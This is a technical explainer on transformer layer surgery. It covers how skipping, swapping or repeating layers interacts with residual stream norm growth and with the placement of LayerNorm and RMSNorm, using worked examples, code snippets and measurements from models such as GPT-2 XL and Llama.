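# Residual Norm Growth and Normalization Placement in Transformer Layer Surgery

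## What layer surgery changes in a transformer

Layer surgery means removing, reordering or repeating whole layers in a trained transformer without retraining it afterwards. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, consists of a stack of layers, often several dozen. The layers share one design but have different weights (the numbers that training adjusts). All of them take in and output vectors of the same length, so a few lines of code can remove a layer or swap two, and the altered model will still produce an output, though it may be a poor one.

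People skip layers to reduce the computation a model needs, and repeat them to do more computation with the same weights. Others alter layers to learn what they do. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to see how much the later layers depended on each one.

### Tokens, sublayers and the residual stream

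A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, called its embedding. The layers then transform this sequence of vectors without changing its length. Each layer has two sublayers. The self-attention sublayer carries information between tokens. For each token, it computes a weighted sum of vectors derived from the tokens in the text, with weights that come from comparing that token's "query" vector with every token's "key" vector. In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask limits the sum to the token itself and those before it. The MLP sublayer (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward network) processes each token separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson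 and colleagues, 2025) defines both sublayers in full.

Neither sublayer replaces the vector that comes in. It computes a second vector, and the model adds the second to the first. The vector that the model keeps for each token, and to which every layer adds its output, is the residual stream. The vector that a layer or sublayer adds is its update. Let h₀ be the embedding and hₗ the stream after layer l. Then

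hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + uₗ(hₗ₋₁)

where uₗ is the sum of the layer's attention update and its MLP update. (The MLP reads the stream after the attention sublayer has added to it, so the second update depends on the first.) Csordás and colleagues define a layer's contribution in the same way, as the stream after the layer minus the stream before it. For a stack of six layers the stream at the end is a running sum:

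h₆ = h₀ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + u₄ + u₅ + u₆

A final matrix turns h₆ into a probability for each possible next token.

Each update in this sum depends on the stream that the layer reads. If layer 4 is skipped, layer 5 computes its update from a stream that lacks u₄, so u₅ changes as well, and layer 6 inherits both differences. These secondary changes are the main reason surgery is hard to predict. If each layer added the same vector whatever it received, skipping layer 4 would remove only u₄, and the order of the layers would not matter, because addition gives the same total in any order.

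### The two normalization formulas

Transformers also contain normalization steps, which bring a vector to a standard size. Two formulas cover almost all language models. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced the older one. For a vector x with d coordinates,

LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + b

Here μ is the mean of the d coordinates, σ² is their variance, and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The model learns the gain vector g and the bias vector b in training.

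The newer formula leaves out the mean. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, argued that LayerNorm owes its success to the rescaling, and that subtracting the mean adds cost for little benefit. They divided by the root mean square of the coordinates instead:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √((1/d) Σ xᵢ² + ε)

The two formulas give the same result when the coordinates of x have a mean of zero and the bias b is zero. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports that most open-weight language models released since 2023 use RMSNorm, including the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek families.

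For example, suppose x = (1, 7, 1, 7), every entry of the gain is one, the bias is zero, and ε is ignored. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so LayerNorm gives (−1, 1, −1, 1). The root mean square is 5, so RMSNorm gives (0.2, 1.4, 0.2, 1.4). Multiplying x by ten changes neither result, because the divisor also grows tenfold. Adding 1 to every coordinate of the original x leaves the LayerNorm result unchanged but shifts the RMSNorm result to about (0.34, 1.37, 0.34, 1.37). Both formulas therefore discard the overall size of a vector, and LayerNorm also discards its mean. Apart from the gain, RMSNorm preserves the direction of its input and gives the output a fixed length of √d.

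The gain is written as γ in some papers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call it the scale vector in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, and point out that it is redundant in principle when a matrix multiplication directly follows it, because multiplying the coordinates by g and then applying a matrix W is the same as applying the single matrix W·diag(g). For surgery, it is simplest to treat such a gain as part of the layer that follows it and to move the two together.

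The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The two original papers omit it from their formulas. *LEMON* (2023), a paper on enlarging trained models, puts it under the root in both formulas, as above, whereas *Introduction to Transformers* (Xiao and Zhu, 2023) adds it to the standard deviation. ε rarely has much effect on the result. Example code for one model in Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* sets it to 10⁻⁶, which changes the result by about half a part in a million for a vector whose coordinates have a mean square of 1. But the cancellation of size is exact only when ε is zero, and it fails for a vector so small that its mean square comes near ε.

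### Pre-norm and post-norm layers

The formula for a normalization leaves open where in the layer it stands. Write f for a sublayer, either attention or MLP, and x for the stream that reaches it. The two main arrangements are

post-norm: y = Norm(x + f(x))

pre-norm: y = x + f(Norm(x))

and each layer applies its equation twice, once for attention and once for the MLP. In a post-norm layer the model adds the update and then normalizes the stream itself. In a pre-norm layer the sublayer reads a normalized copy, and its update goes into the stream, which nothing has normalized. A pre-norm model needs one more normalization after the last layer, before the final matrix.

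The original transformer (2017) and Google's BERT (2018) used post-norm. Several groups proposed pre-norm in 2018 and 2019 to make deeper models easier to train. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020) explained that post-norm models are harder to train because the expected gradients near the output are large at the start of training, so training has to begin with very small steps. In a pre-norm model, the gradients are well behaved at that stage.

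Large language models now mostly use pre-norm, though in 2023 Xiao and Zhu still described both pre-norm and post-norm as widely used. Yang and colleagues call pre-norm the current standard, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) leaves post-norm out of its analysis because modern transformers have replaced it. *LayerRoPE* (2026) counts GPT-OSS, Mistral 7B, Llama 3 and Qwen3.5 among the pre-norm models. Raschka describes two exceptions. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, normalizes the output of each sublayer before adding it to the stream, and Google's Gemma 3 normalizes both before and after the sublayer. An output norm is a normalization applied only to the sublayer's output, before that output is added to the stream.

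The running sum above is exact only when nothing normalizes the stream between layers. In a pre-norm model, h₆ is the embedding plus six updates, and the stream's norm can grow from layer to layer. In a post-norm model, each normalization rescales the whole stream, including the updates from all earlier layers.

### The operations, on a stack of six layers

The operations below start from a six-layer model whose layers ran in the order 1 2 3 4 5 6 during training. Each one changes the order and leaves the weights unchanged. A join is a place in the new order where a layer receives the output of a layer that did not come directly before it in training. In the table, 3→5 means layer 5 receives the output of layer 3.

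| Operation | New order | Joins |
|---|---|---|
| Skip layer 4 | 1 2 3 5 6 | 3→5 |
| Swap neighbours 3 and 4 | 1 2 4 3 5 6 | 2→4, 4→3, 3→5 |
| Reverse layers 2 to 5 | 1 5 4 3 2 6 | 1→5, 5→4, 4→3, 3→2, 2→6 |
| Run 3 and 4 in parallel and average | 1 2 (3, 4) 5 6 | 2→4, average of 3 and 4→5 |
| Repeat layer 3 | 1 2 3 3 4 5 6 | 3→3 |
| Repeat the block 3–4 | 1 2 3 4 3 4 5 6 | 4→3 |

Skipping layer 4 sets h₄ equal to h₃, so layer 5 receives the residual stream as it was after layer 3. This creates one join, 3→5. Skipping both layers 3 and 4 also creates only one join, 2→5, but removes two updates, so the number of joins is a poor guide to how much an operation changes the model.

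Even swapping layers 3 and 4 creates three joins. Layer 4 reads h₂, which lacks layer 3's update. Layer 3 then reads a stream that already contains layer 4's update. Layer 5 reads a stream containing both updates, as it did in training, but each was computed from the wrong input. A reversal has the same effects on a larger scale. In the example, every layer after the first follows a join, even though the first and last layers stay in place.

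The parallel case is easier to follow as an equation. Layers 3 and 4 both read h₂, one produces h₂ + u₃(h₂) and the other h₂ + u₄(h₂), and the average is

h₂ + ½u₃(h₂) + ½u₄(h₂)

The stream keeps its full weight, while each update shrinks to half. With k layers in parallel, each update would shrink to 1/k. Adding the updates at full size is a different operation and leaves more in the stream. Layer 3 receives exactly the same input as in training, so there is no join in front of it. There is a join in front of layer 4 and another in front of layer 5, which receives an average instead of layer 4's output.

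Repetition makes the fewest joins for the computation it adds. When layer 3 runs twice, the second pass reads a stream that already contains the layer's own update and adds u₃(h₃) to it. Layer 4 still follows layer 3, so there is no join between them. When a block of any length runs twice, its layers stay in order, and the only join is where the end of the block feeds its beginning.

A join can also involve the embedding or the final normalization. Skipping layer 1 sends the raw embedding into layer 2, and skipping layer 6 sends h₅ to the final normalization. The effect of a join also extends past the next layer. In the stack that skips layer 4, layer 6 follows layer 5 as in training, but the stream it reads lacks u₄.

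### Three ways in which a state can be unfamiliar

At a join, a layer can receive a state that differs from the states it received in training by its overall size, its direction, or a few extreme coordinates. These differences need separate treatment because they have different remedies.

The residual norm is the size of a token's state in the residual stream, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates). In pre-norm models it tends to grow with depth, so a late layer moved earlier receives states with smaller norms than it did in training, and an early layer moved later receives states with larger ones. Multiplying each token's state by the right factor corrects the norm. In some models a normalization already rescales the layer's input, but the layer's update may still be too large or too small for the residual stream it is added to.

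A mismatch in direction is harder to correct than one in length. The vectors (1, 7, 1, 7) and (7, 1, 7, 1) have the same length and the same mean, and scaling cannot turn one into the other. RMSNorm preserves the difference, giving (0.2, 1.4, 0.2, 1.4) for the first and (1.4, 0.2, 1.4, 0.2) for the second. A correction would have to mix or reweight the coordinates, for instance with a matrix fitted to pairs of states, and that matrix would have to work for many different texts. The alternative is to join only layers whose states already point in similar directions.

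Extreme coordinates change both the size and the direction of a state, but in practice they are a separate matter because the change is concentrated in so few numbers. Many trained models produce massive activations, which are extreme values in a few fixed coordinates at a few tokens. Particular layers write these values and later layers cancel them. Suppose the last coordinate of the example were 700 instead of 7. The root mean square rises from 5 to about 350, and RMSNorm returns roughly (0.003, 0.02, 0.003, 2). The first three coordinates did not change, but their normalized values are seventy times smaller than before. Skipping or repeating the layer that writes such a value can therefore change what every later layer reads at that token. Rescaling the whole vector does not restore a missing extreme value, so the first precaution is to find the layers that write and cancel these values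 and leave them in place.

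## Identifying where a model normalizes and what a moved layer reads

A change in the size of the residual stream affects the input to a layer's weights only if the model doesn't normalize the stream first. Most current models do normalize it first, which cancels the overall size of the incoming state.

### Scale invariance in a pre-norm layer

Multiply a vector x by a positive number c. The mean square of its coordinates grows by a factor of c², so the root mean square, RMS(x), grows by a factor of c. Leaving out ε,

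RMSNorm(cx) = g ⊙ cx / (c · RMS(x)) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x) = RMSNorm(x)

The same happens in LayerNorm. The mean becomes cμ and the standard deviation cσ, so the fraction is c(x − μ) / cσ, and c cancels again. (A negative c would reverse the sign of the fraction, which is why the rule needs c > 0.)

With ε back in place, and m for the mean square of x, the RMS-normalized vector before the gain is

cx / √(c²m + ε) = x / √(m + ε/c²)

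Multiplying the input by c therefore has the same effect as dividing ε by c². The cancellation becomes more exact as the stream's norm grows, and it breaks down only when the norm is very small. With a mean square of m = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and c = 1/1000, the term ε/c² is 1, and the output is only 0.71 times its proper length. Real streams rarely get close to being that small. In a pre-norm model that Li, Han and colleagues (2026) trained for comparison in *SiameseNorm*, the states start with a norm of about 2 and √d is about 45, so their mean square is about 0.002, which is still some two thousand times an ε of 10⁻⁶.

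Normalization treats each token separately, so c can differ between tokens. If a join makes the first token's state five times too long and all the others twice too long, the layer still reads the same normalized states as it would have without the error.

A pre-norm sublayer that receives ch instead of h thus computes the same update, f(Norm(ch)) = f(Norm(h)), but adds it to a residual stream with a different norm. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that the sublayer has no information about that norm and cannot adjust to it, so the same update barely changes the direction of a stream with a large norm but changes it considerably when the norm is small.

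An error in the size of the incoming stream h does not affect the attention sublayer's update, but it changes the direction the MLP reads, because the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it. Suppose h has length 10 and the attention update has length 1, at a right angle to h. The MLP then reads a direction about 6° away from h. If the join delivers h at a tenth of its length, attention writes the same update, but the MLP reads a direction 45° away from h. Scale invariance is therefore exact for the first sublayer after a join and only approximate for the rest of the layer. The approximation is good when updates are small relative to the stream. Models that run attention and MLP in parallel on the same incoming stream avoid the problem within a layer, but not in the layers after it. *LayerRoPE* lists Phi-2 and Pythia among these models.

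Differences in direction get no such protection. Apart from a shift in the mean, which LayerNorm removes, they pass through to the weights.

### The gain belongs to one depth

Each pre-norm sublayer also multiplies the normalized stream by its own gain, which training fits to the stream at that sublayer's depth. *LayerRoPE* compares the gains of 16 open-weight language models from nine families. In Llama 2 7B, the average gain before the MLP rises almost steadily from layer to layer. The gain vector also changes direction. In a two-dimensional projection designed to preserve the distances between all the layers' vectors, successive layers trace an arc of about 143°.

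About 99% of the coordinates grow along the same curve through the layers, so going from layer 5 to layer 25 multiplies them all by the same factor. The change in direction comes from the remaining 1%. Some of these coordinates have a gain near zero in every layer. Others have a high gain before attention and a low gain before the MLP, or the reverse, and the size of the difference depends on the layer.

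The shared factor does no harm in layer surgery as long as the gain moves with its layer. The normalized input has a fixed length and the gain scales it by the same factor as in training, so the matrices receive inputs of the same size as before. Moving only the matrices can change that size. If the gain in front of the MLP averages 0.2 in layer 5 and 0.4 in layer 25, putting layer 25's MLP behind layer 5's gain would roughly halve the MLP's input. The 1% is an obstacle even when the layer and gain move together. A gain that damps a coordinate because that coordinate is large at depth 25 will also damp it at depth 5, where it may be small and useful. Conversely, a coordinate that the layers around depth 5 suppress enters the moved layer at full strength.

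How serious this is varies by model. In every pre-norm model that *LayerRoPE* examines, the gains before attention show no clear dependence on depth, and neither do the MLP gains in Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and the first Gemma. The first and last layers often don't follow the pattern of the others. These are measurements of weights, so a gain that varies with depth is only indirect evidence that a moved layer will work badly. Still, they are a reason to prefer short moves and to plot a model's gains before planning long ones.

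### Post-norm layers and the dilution of older content

In a post-norm model, the normalization at the end of each sublayer resets the length of the stream. With gains of one, every layer outputs a state of length √d, so a layer at a join receives a state of the same length as in training. Overall scale is therefore seldom the problem. Xiong and colleagues calculated that in an untrained post-norm model, the sum before each layer's last normalization has an expected squared length of 1.5d at every depth. They found that in an untrained pre-norm model, the stream's expected squared length after l layers is between (1 + l/2)d and (1 + 3l/2)d, or between 13d and 37d after 24 layers.

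A post-norm sublayer has no normalization at its input, so it depends on the preceding layer to normalize the state it reads. This matters when two layers run in parallel and their outputs are averaged. If the outputs have length √d and are at a right angle, their average has length 0.71√d, and the next sublayer reads that shorter vector. In a pre-norm model, the next normalization would cancel the loss. The normalization's gain is also harder to assign in post-norm. In pre-norm, the scaled result goes only into the following sublayer, but in post-norm it also goes into the stream, so the gain can't be folded into the next matrix without changing the rest of the model. If layer 4 is removed, layer 5 reads a state that carries layer 3's last gain instead of layer 4's.

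The larger difference lies in what each normalization does to older content. Assume that every update is independent of the stream, so that squared lengths add, and that every update is as long as the normalized stream. Each post-norm sublayer then adds a vector of equal length and divides the sum by √2. Writing x₀ for the original state,

- after one sublayer: x₀/√2 + u₁/√2
- after two: x₀/2 + u₁/2 + u₂/√2
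- after n: 2^(−n/2) · x₀ + … + uₙ/√2

In the pre-norm case, adding n updates of the same length as x₀ increases the stream's length by a factor of √(n + 1). After a later layer normalizes that stream, x₀ and each update have an amplitude of 1/√(n + 1). For n = 10, x₀ keeps 0.03 of its amplitude in the post-norm model and 0.30 in the pre-norm model.

The same assumptions give the change in direction at a join. A layer has two sublayers, so skipping one post-norm layer removes two updates and two divisions by √2. At any depth, the next layer then receives a state 60° away from the one it would otherwise have received, and everything written before the gap has twice its usual amplitude. Repeating a layer would halve that amplitude. In pre-norm, the angle depends on how much the stream has already accumulated. It is about 55° if the skipped layer is the first, 25° if it wrote the ninth and tenth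 updates, and 8° if it wrote the 99th and 100th. The angle would shrink much less with depth in a pre-norm model whose updates grow along with its stream, so the lengths of the updates and the stream have to be measured.

In *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020) worked out the same contrast to explain why post-norm models are hard to train. They calculated the share of a sublayer's output variance that comes from its own update. If all updates have equal variance, this share is 1/i for the i-th term of a pre-norm sum and constant for post-norm. Counting the embedding as the first term, the n-th update's share is 1/(n + 1), as above. They also measured how much sublayer outputs depended on each update in six-layer translation models. In the untrained pre-norm model, outputs depended about equally on all earlier updates. During training, each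 sublayer's output came to depend more on its own update, but still less than in the post-norm model.

They used these shares to estimate how far a small random change to the weights moves the output of an untrained model. The squared change in output is proportional to the sum of the shares, so it grows with log N in pre-norm and with N in post-norm, where N is the number of layers. For N = 24, the pre-norm sum is about 3.8, against 12 for a post-norm model in which each share is one half. The measured output changes fitted these laws closely for random noise (R² = 0.99) and less well for real optimizer steps (R² = 0.75). This is a reason to expect post-norm models to react more strongly to surgery, but it doesn't show that they do, because removing a layer from a trained model is a large and far from random change.

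Both calculations depend heavily on the size of the updates. Let r be the length of an update divided by the length of x₀. After n sublayers, x₀ keeps (1 + r²)^(−n/2) of its amplitude in post-norm and 1/√(1 + nr²) in pre-norm. In the untrained models that Xiong and colleagues analysed, the MLP update has half the squared length of its input, because the nonlinear function sets negative values to zero. With r² = ½ and n = 10, x₀ keeps 0.13 of its amplitude in post-norm and 0.41 in pre-norm. With r = 0.1 and the same n, both values are 0.95, so the placement of the normalization hardly matters.

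### Mixed placements

Many models combine these arrangements or add to them. The table gives the equation for one sublayer. "Size reaches f" means that a state with the wrong norm changes the input to f.

| Placement | New stream | Size reaches f? | Length of the update set by | Stream normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | x + f(Norm(x)) | No | f | Only after the last layer |
| Output norm alone (OLMo 2) | x + Norm(f(x)) | Yes | The output gain | Only after the last layer |
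| Input and output norm (Gemma 2, GLM-4 9B) | x + Norm(f(Norm(x))) | No | The output gain | Only after the last layer |
| Post-norm | Norm(x + f(x)) | Yes, but the previous sublayer has fixed it | f | After every sublayer |
| Double norm (KEEL, KiteNorm) | Norm(x + f(Norm(x))) | No | f | After every sublayer |

Labels most often obscure the design of OLMo 2. *LayerRoPE* counts it as post-norm but explains in a footnote that it normalizes each sublayer's output before adding it to the residual stream. OLMo 2 doesn't normalize the stream between layers, so the stream's norm can grow as in pre-norm. It doesn't normalize the sublayer's input either, so a moved layer reads the stream at its actual norm. Attention scores are products of queries and keys, both proportional to the input, so doubling the stream's norm would quadruple the scores and concentrate attention on fewer tokens. OLMo 2 prevents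 this by also normalizing its queries and keys, but its MLP has no such safeguard. The output normalization gives the MLP's update its usual norm, though the update may point in a different direction.

Peri-norm, also called sandwich norm, normalizes both input and output. A moved layer then reads the stream as a pre-norm layer does, but its own output gain largely determines the length of the update it writes. *LayerRoPE* finds that the output gains of the MLPs in Gemma 2 9B and GLM-4 9B grow almost steadily with depth. The shared factor that was harmless at the input therefore matters at the output, because a late layer moved to an early position still writes an update of the length typical of late layers.

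Mix-LN, also called mix-norm, uses post-norm in the first layers and pre-norm in the rest, so layers are not interchangeable between the two parts. If the residual stream's norm had grown to ten times √d, a post-norm layer moved into the pre-norm part would shrink it back to √d, and every later update would be ten times as large relative to the stream. A pre-norm layer moved into the post-norm part would pass an unnormalized sum to a layer without an input norm.

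### Attempts to revive post-norm

Researchers remain interested in post-norm because of its results when training succeeds. Liu and colleagues compared the two placements in 15 training settings. Pre-norm converged in all 15 and post-norm in only eight, but in seven of those eight post-norm gave the better model. Recent comparisons favour pre-norm. Li and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters and measured perplexity, a text-prediction score where lower is better. At their lowest learning rate, post-norm reached 12.6 and pre-norm 11.2, and at the next rate post-norm failed to converge. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tuned small models much more thoroughly than usual and also found that pre-norm works better as models grow.

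The newer variants keep normalizing the stream but limit how much each sublayer changes it. *KiteNorm* (Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues, 2026) uses scale invariance to show that Norm(a·x + c·f(x)) depends only on the ratio c/a, so enlarging the stream before the addition is the same as shrinking the update. DeepNorm, an earlier method for very deep models, enlarges the stream by (2L)^(1/4) in a model with L layers, or about 2.8 for 32 layers. If the update is as long as the stream was before the enlargement, the original content keeps 0.55 of its amplitude after ten sublayers, compared with 0.03 in the original post-norm design. KiteNorm multiplies the update by 1/(2L). In a 12-layer model, with the same assumption about the unscaled update, the original content would keep 0.98 of its amplitude after all 24 sublayers. Both methods count as post-norm but dilute old content far less than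 the original design, so the label alone is a poor predictor of what skipping a layer will do.

KiteNorm also applies a penalty during training whenever the variance of the sum before the outer normalization exceeds 1, and it uses the double norm from KEEL, a slightly earlier proposal, but replaces each gain vector with a single number. That replacement would help surgery. The outer normalization of one sublayer multiplies all coordinates by the same number and adds the same constant to all of them, and the inner LayerNorm of the next sublayer removes both if the number is positive. The next sublayer's normalized input therefore doesn't depend on its predecessor's gain, and its own gain scales all coordinates equally, though directions can still differ. In the main comparison by Trochelmann and colleagues, KiteNorm reached a perplexity of 19.1, against 20.2 for pre-norm and 24.8 for plain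 post-norm.

SiameseNorm keeps two streams for each token. A sublayer reads the sum of a normalized stream X and a normalized copy of an unnormalized stream Y, with one more normalization applied to the sum. Its update goes into both:

X ← Norm(X + update)

Y ← Y + update

The design responds to two problems that Li and colleagues call dilution and distortion. In pre-norm, late updates hardly affect a large stream (dilution). In post-norm, each normalization rescales everything accumulated so far (distortion). At the two learning rates mentioned above, SiameseNorm reached perplexities of 10.6 and 10.4, compared with 11.2 and 10.8 for pre-norm. A moved layer faces both problems at once, since its update may be too small for Y and too large for X. Skipping a layer here means carrying both streams past it unchanged.

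Li and colleagues balance the streams by multiplying the update that goes into X by 1/√(l + 1), where l is the layer's index. Such factors are easy to overlook in surgery. A layer at index 20 has a factor of 0.22, which becomes 0.41 if the code recomputes it after the layer moves to index 5. Layer-Norm Scaling, a pre-norm variant, applies a factor of the same form to the input of each sublayer. KiteNorm's factor changes if the code recalculates L after a removal. Storing the trained value with the layer is safest, so that any change of scale is deliberate.

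### Finding the placement in a model's code

The most reliable evidence is the function that runs a single layer, at the two lines where it adds an update to the stream. In simplified code, the main placements look like this:

```
# pre-norm
x = x + attention(norm1(x))
x = x + mlp(norm2(x))

# post-norm
x = norm1(x + attention(x))
x = norm2(x + mlp(x))

# output norm alone
x = x + norm1(attention(x))
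x = x + norm2(mlp(x))
```

All three create the same two normalization modules, so a printed list of a model's modules does not distinguish them. Module names can also mislead. Llama-style models have a "post-attention norm", and *LayerRoPE* uses that name for the normalization before the MLP. It runs after attention, but the model is pre-norm. Placement can also change between versions of a model. The first Gemma is pre-norm, while Gemma 2 has norms before and after each sublayer. Gemma 2 also stores its gains as differences from one, so code that compares gains between models has to add one to them first.

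Where the code is hard to follow, counting the calls to normalization modules during one run of the model narrows the choice. The steps that Xiong and colleagues list for the two basic layer types give two calls per layer for each, plus a final one for pre-norm. For a model with 32 layers, the counts are:

| Placement | Calls | With 32 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | 2L | 64 |
| Pre-norm | 2L + 1 | 65 |
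| Output norm alone | 2L + 1 | 65 |
| Double norm | 4L | 128 |
| Input and output norm | 4L + 1 | 129 |

The number of normalization calls doesn't always identify where a model normalizes. Pre-norm and output-norm models both make 65 calls, as does a post-norm model that also normalizes its embeddings. Normalizing queries and keys adds two calls per layer, which gives a pre-norm model the same count as one with norms on both sides of each sublayer. Some fast implementations merge the residual addition and the normalization into one operation, which a counter attached to the modules may miss.

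Recording the input to each normalization usually shows where a model normalizes. In pre-norm, the first normalization in a layer receives exactly the vector that entered the layer. An output norm receives the sublayer's raw output, and a post-norm normalization receives the sum of that output and the residual stream.

Two numerical checks work without access to the inner modules' inputs. In a post-norm model with RMSNorm, dividing a layer's output by its last gain, coordinate by coordinate, gives a root mean square of 1 for every token. With LayerNorm, subtracting the bias before dividing gives a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The second check multiplies one layer's input by ten and compares the attention update with the original. If the update changes by more than rounding, nothing normalizes the sublayer's input. An unchanged update usually means that there is an input norm,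 but it still needs to be confirmed in the code. OLMo 2 gives the same result without an input norm, because its normalized queries and keys keep the attention scores the same and its output norm cancels the tenfold increase in the values. This check is best run on several layers, including the first and the last, because a model such as Mix-LN changes its norm placement partway up the stack.

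## Measuring how the residual norm grows and what a moved layer writes

In a pre-norm model, the length of the residual stream barely affects the update a layer computes, but it determines how much that update changes the stream. Predicting the effect of moving a layer therefore requires the lengths of both the stream and the update at every layer. One run of the unaltered model on some text provides both.

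### Recording the norms

For one token, let Nₗ be the length of the residual stream after layer l. The growth factor gₗ is Nₗ/Nₗ₋₁, and the relative update size rₗ is the length of uₗ divided by Nₗ₋₁. The cosine cₗ of the angle between the update and the stream connects the two. It is 1 when both point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and negative when the update partly opposes the stream. Expanding the squared length of hₗ₋₁ + uₗ gives

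gₗ² = 1 + 2rₗcₗ + rₗ²

An update 30% as long as the stream lengthens it by 30% if both point the same way, but by only 4.4% at a right angle. With a cosine of −0.15, the stream keeps its length. Growth alone therefore doesn't reveal how much a layer changes the stream, and it is worth recording all three quantities:

```
for i, layer in enumerate(layers):
    before = x.float()
    x = layer(x)
    update = x.float() - before
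    stream_norm[i] = before.norm(dim=-1)
    relative_update[i] = update.norm(dim=-1) / stream_norm[i]
    cosine[i] = cosine_similarity(update, before, dim=-1)
```

Converting to 32-bit numbers guards against overflow, because float16 can't hold numbers above 65,504 and the square of a coordinate of 256 already exceeds that. The subtraction gives the true update only if nothing normalizes the stream inside the layer, so it doesn't work for post-norm models. Csordás and colleagues measure the two sublayers separately by dividing the norm of each update by the norm of the stream that the model adds it to. For attention, that is the stream entering the layer. For the MLP, it is that stream plus the attention update.

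This gives one value per layer and token, and the median over tokens is the safest summary. The first token needs a separate curve because its norm often follows a different course. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that the first token's norm peaks at 310 times the normal level in layer 2 of Llama 3.1 8B. If one token in a text of 100 had a norm 310 times that of the others, the mean would be about four times the typical norm, and the median wouldn't change.

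On a logarithmic axis, a constant growth factor appears as a straight line, while the sum of equal, independent updates appears as a curve that flattens. On a straight stretch between layers a and b, the growth factor per layer is (N_b/N_a)^(1/(b−a)).

By default, the library TransformerLens subtracts the mean from all weights that write into the residual stream, so the coordinates of every state average zero. This doesn't affect the output of a LayerNorm model, but it reduces the stream's norm. Norms from two tools are comparable only if both treat the mean the same way.

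### Growth in GPT-2 XL

In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer pre-norm model that OpenAI released in 2019, the residual norm grows unusually steadily. Measured over dozens of prompts, excluding the first token, it grows by a factor of about 1.045 per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, becoming 4.9 times as large over those 36 layers. The outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers grow at about the same rate, although the attention outputs fall behind from around layer 30.

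In many other models, the norm also grows exponentially over long stretches of layers. In GPT-2 small and DistilGPT-2, the growth factor rises with depth. In some EleutherAI models, the norm shrinks in places, so pre-norm doesn't automatically cause exponential growth.

A growth factor sets a minimum for the updates. The sum of several vectors is never longer than their lengths added together, so if a and m are the attention and MLP updates of one layer,

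g − 1 ≤ (‖a‖ + ‖m‖) / ‖h‖

where h is the stream entering the layer. At g = 1.045, the two updates must total at least 4.5% of the stream. They reach this minimum only if both point exactly along it. At a right angle to the stream, the layer's combined update would have to be 30% as long as the stream to produce the same growth. The measured outputs of GPT-2 XL lie in between. They are too short to explain the growth if they are independent of the stream, and more than long enough if they are parallel to it. Its updates must therefore point partly along the existing stream.

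### Longer updates from equally long inputs

Every sublayer of GPT-2 XL receives a normalized input, so a longer stream can't in itself cause longer updates. Later layers may produce longer updates because their weights give longer vectors for any input, or because the content of the stream changes with depth. Two normalized states can have the same length but contain different numbers of features, which are properties of the text that the model represents as directions. For example, an MLP might have two neurons, each of which outputs 1 if it detects its feature and 0 otherwise. A state with one of the features then gives an output of length 1, and a state with both gives an output of length √2.

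A moved layer keeps the length of what it writes if the weights set that length, but if the content sets it, the length depends on the layer's new position.

Random inputs can separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the inputs, because they don't depend on depth. When each MLP in GPT-2 XL is given normalized random vectors, the output norm still grows exponentially from layer 30 to layer 43, at the same rate as in normal use. The weights therefore account for much of the growth in those layers. Surprisingly, the norms of the individual MLP matrices don't rise at that rate. The growth may come partly from an increasing share of active neurons. In normal use that share rises exponentially from layer 5 to about layer 20, and with random inputs it also rises exponentially with depth.

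Attention shows a similar pattern. Each layer has 25 attention heads, and the product of a head's value and output matrices determines what the head writes, given the tokens it attends to. The norms of these products grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs.

Both tests reproduce the growth rate but not the actual lengths. Random inputs activate about four times as many MLP neurons as real states. Summed over all heads, the attention matrices turn a random input into a vector about five times as long as the real attention output. The calculation ignores which tokens each head attends to, which may explain part of that gap.

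### Erasing and overshadowing

One explanation for why training produces such weights is that features are hard to erase. To remove a feature, a sublayer has to write the same vector with the opposite sign. The normalized input gives the feature's share of the stream but not its length, so the sublayer can only subtract an amount that suits the typical stream at its depth. If a token's stream is 25% longer than typical, a fifth of the feature remains. Overshadowing avoids this problem. If every layer writes a slightly longer update than the one before, old features lose weight relative to new ones, whatever the length of the stream.

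Growth of 4.5% per layer shrinks a feature slowly, halving its relative size in about 16 layers. An experiment on GPT-2 XL, in which each sublayer reads only what a limited window of preceding layers wrote, gives a rough idea of how long old content stays useful. The model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, is almost 9 with the shortest windows and falls towards the intact model's 3.14 as they lengthen. It falls fastest between windows of 10 and 25 layers. Content that old has shrunk to between 64% and 33% of its original relative size, but the model still depends on it. Part of the improvement occurs because longer windows leave more of the early layers unaffected. A window of 20 layers, for example, doesn't affect the first 20.

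The models whose norm shrinks in places are evidence against the claim that erasing is too hard, and so is the first token. The first token can attend only to itself, so when every text opens with the same marker, its state is always the same and a fixed update can cancel part of it exactly.

The cosines in newer models are more direct evidence. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the cosines are positive for a short stretch near the bottom of the stack, mostly negative through the rest of the first half, and then abruptly turn positive around the middle. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) reports the same sequence in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The change to positive values usually comes 55% to 75% of the way up, and its relative position hardly depends on model size.

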